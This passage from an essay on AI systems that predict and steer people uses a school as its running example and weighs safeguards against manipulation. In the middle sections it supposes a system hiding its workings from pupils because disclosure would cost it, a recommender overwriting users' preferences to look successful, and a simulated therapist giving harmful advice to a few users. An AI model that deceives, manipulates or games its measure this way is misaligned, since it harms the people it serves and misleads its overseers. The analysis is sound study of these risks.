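A newer model erred in the other direction. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their fellow Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message changed real people's beliefs about what others think by 0.35 standard deviations, but the simulated people's by only 0.07, even though the model recognised the experiment in all 20 checks. A correction that halves GPT-4's predictions would have made this prediction less accurate.

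A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still estimate a message's effects poorly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small, older language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors about effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

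The models were worst at predicting what people did. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action among real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulations, so that model greatly overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote some messages to argue the opposite, the predicted attitudes mostly moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. A school that relied on such a model might choose a scheme that makes pupils say they value school without getting them to attend.

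Other researchers have trained models on some experiments and tested them on others. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, used 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. In studies left out of the training, the training brought the model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model called Chiron and sets aside 15 of 78 scenario experiments to test it. These are the right kind of test, but responding to a written scenario is still very different from spending a year with a mentor.

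A model that has passed the usual checks can also fail under new conditions. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that predictions based on language models often relied on accidental patterns and could even reverse a true relationship outside their training conditions. Standard validation did not reveal this. For now, a school can use simulations to help decide which trials to run first, but not to replace the trials.

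### Steering without prediction

Better models will probably close some of these gaps, but there may be a limit. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, which is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically too, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable even for a superintelligence. That might make people harder to manipulate.

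Readers of the post replied that control doesn't require long-range prediction. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for a whole game, but keeps the ball where the next shot is manageable. The school's system could likewise check a pupil's attendance every week and adjust the pupil's help, without knowing in September whether the pupil would graduate.

This reply seems right, but steering by feedback has a drawback. One reader added that control over a chaotic system ends once contact stops. A system that can't predict a pupil's next three years may have to watch and intervene throughout them. It then relies less on prediction but has more influence over the pupil, and its records contain even less about how pupils manage without it.

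### When people learn of the model

How people respond to an action can also depend on why they think it was taken. Suppose praise from a teacher lowers a pupil's risk of dropping out from 40% to 30%. The system detects this effect and starts sending teachers instructions on whom to praise and when. The 30% figure comes from pupils who thought their teachers meant the praise. A pupil who learns of the arrangement may take praise as a sign of being on the at-risk list, and that pupil's risk might rise to 45%.

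This is Lucas's warning about new policies, applied to a single pupil. Even a perfectly cooperative pupil would respond differently to praise that a computer had scheduled.

The school could retrain the model on pupils who know about it, but some will know more than others, and what they know will change as they talk. Secrecy would be simpler, and if M_t is accurate only for pupils who don't know about it, the school has a reason to keep them from finding out, even if nobody set out to deceive them. A benevolent system could also choose secrecy, because it forecasts that disclosure would cause more pupils to drop out.

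### When help changes what people want

So far U has stayed fixed. But schools change what pupils want, and what they want affects how well things have gone for them. Suppose a pupil who loves music could take a music course or an accountancy course:

| Course | Value by the pupil's present wants | Value by the wants the course would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 8 | 6 |
| Accountancy | 4 | 9 |

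A system that went by the pupil's present wants would choose music. One that learned from surveys of former pupils would choose accountancy, and its records would then include more and more contented accountants. The systems differ in whether they judge the choice by the pupil's present preferences or later ones. Neither choice depends on a factual error, and data about responses cannot settle which preferences should count.

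The second system, unlike the first, can raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. A recommender trained for the long term can do the same. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still look successful if its owner measured only engagement.

Present wants aren't always the better standard, though. Many adults are glad that someone made them learn to read. Ashton and Franklin suggest looking at what people want to want, which tends to be more stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change even these deeper wishes, and perhaps twelve years of school can too.

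They add that people care about how their preferences change. A pupil may be happy to come to like accountancy by trying it, but unhappy to come to like it because the system hid the music course. Both histories could produce the same adult with the same satisfaction score, so a system that measures only outcomes can't distinguish them.

### Two views of steering

One view is that some influence is unavoidable, so the task is to choose it well. Carroll and colleagues take this view of recommenders, because any recommender a company picks will affect what people come to like. Similarly, a school that offers no tutors still affects its pupils, and if it refuses to predict the effects, it still makes a choice, but without knowing its likely results.

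This argument shows that a school can't be neutral, but that is a poor defence of a particular influence the school could easily have avoided. Some kinds of influence are also riskier than others. A timetable affects every pupil and doesn't adapt to anyone's weaknesses, whereas a system that searches for whatever works on each pupil may find the few who are vulnerable, much as the simulated therapist learned to give harmful advice to 2% of users.

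The other view is that a steerer that helped form people's responses can't treat those responses as given facts about them. Ashton and Franklin note that after a system has repeatedly learned from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has discovered what they are like, they have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit it. Suppose a model predicts that a pupil won't study without a tutor. If the school has supplied tutors since the pupil was six, the prediction partly describes the effect of the school's tutoring.

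The difference affects what excuses someone who steers people can give. In Plantinga's defence, God allows evil because free people would have done wrong in every feasible world. This defence works only if God had no part in making it true that they would. A school that says "we did the best we could, given how our pupils respond" can use the same defence only for responses it didn't help to produce.

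The second view also has a weakness. A pupil who can't study alone needs a tutor now, whoever is to blame, and withdrawing the tutor to correct the school's mistake would harm the pupil. So the view can't require a steerer to ignore the responses it has caused, but can require it to consider more actions. A system that treats the pupil's dependence as fixed compares only a tutor with no tutor, and always picks the tutor. A system that treats the dependence as something the school produced and could undo also considers a tutor who gradually teaches the pupil to study alone.

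Understood this way, the two views are compatible. The first is right that the school must choose some influence, and the second rules out treating the results of earlier choices as an independent reason to repeat them. They conflict when a steerer can't tell which responses it caused. On the first view, it should then act on the best estimate available. On the second, it should hold back, or at least leave some people alone for comparison, though those people may miss help that would have worked.

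### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to limit how far the system may change people. It would choose the best action among those with

shift(a) ≤ k

where shift(a) is the forecast distance between a pupil's wants after action a and some baseline. The baselines that Carroll and colleagues used for recommenders could serve here, at the same cost of penalising some harmless changes.

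In a school, each choice of baseline has a problem. Suppose the system may move a pupil's interest in music by at most 5 points a year on a scale of 100. If the baseline resets every year, the rule lets the system move it by 60 points over twelve years. If the baseline stays at its level from when the pupil was six, the rule forbids much of what schools are meant to do. Ashton and Franklin mention a third baseline, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is what the person would have wanted if they had never encountered the system. A system that serves those wants has no incentive to change them, but nobody knows what a pupil who has always been at the school would have wanted without it. With any of these baselines, the rule also relies on M_t to forecast the shift, so an error about an untried action can make a large change look small.

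Another safeguard is to show people their options, with a forecast for each, and let them choose. The school might tell a pupil, "With a tutor, about 30% of pupils like you drop out. With a mentor we would guess 42%, but we have never tried it." Pupils know things about themselves that aren't in the model's data, and their choices can break a self-confirming belief. If 20 pupils in a hundred chose mentors, the system would predict two or three more dropouts than if everyone had a tutor. There would actually be four fewer, and the school would then have records of some mentored pupils.

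The drawbacks are that some pupils will choose badly, the forecasts may affect the pupils, and those who choose mentors may not be typical. The system also still has a good deal of control, because it selects and orders the options. In the browser experiment on search results, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%.

Ashton and Franklin would add a warning about how an option might change the person, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They also suggest that a system could show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct it. A pupil could then explain that they did a term of accountancy homework as a favour to a friend, not because they had become interested in accountancy.

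A third safeguard is a disclosure test, which checks whether a plan would still work if the people it affects knew what the system was doing and why. Tutoring passes because a pupil can know why the tutor is there and still learn algebra. Scheduled praise fails because it works only while pupils don't realize it is scheduled. The test counters the temptation to keep the model secret, and it is consistent with Lucas's advice that policymakers should take the public into their confidence.

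But the test rules out some useful things. Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment would have failed, because teachers who knew that the names were random would have had no reason to expect more of those children. Many of the trials that could correct a system's errors also depend on people not knowing which group they are in. A school could tell everyone in advance that it runs such trials and reveal the details afterwards, which keeps most, but not all, of the benefit of disclosure. The test is also too strict for a pupil who enjoys defying the school, since even good help might fail once that pupil knew the plan.

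Passing the test doesn't make a plan acceptable either. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. Someone may know exactly why an app is hard to put down and still keep using it. So the school should ask whether pupils would agree to the plan, as well as whether it would work on them.

Pupils' agreement is most informative before the plan starts. Former pupils who now enjoy accountancy may well approve of a plan that hid the music course from them, because the plan worked. New pupils' views haven't been shaped by the plan, but they know less about where it leads. The school could ask both groups. If they disagree, it would have to decide how much of the former pupils' approval reflects experience and how much the school produced.
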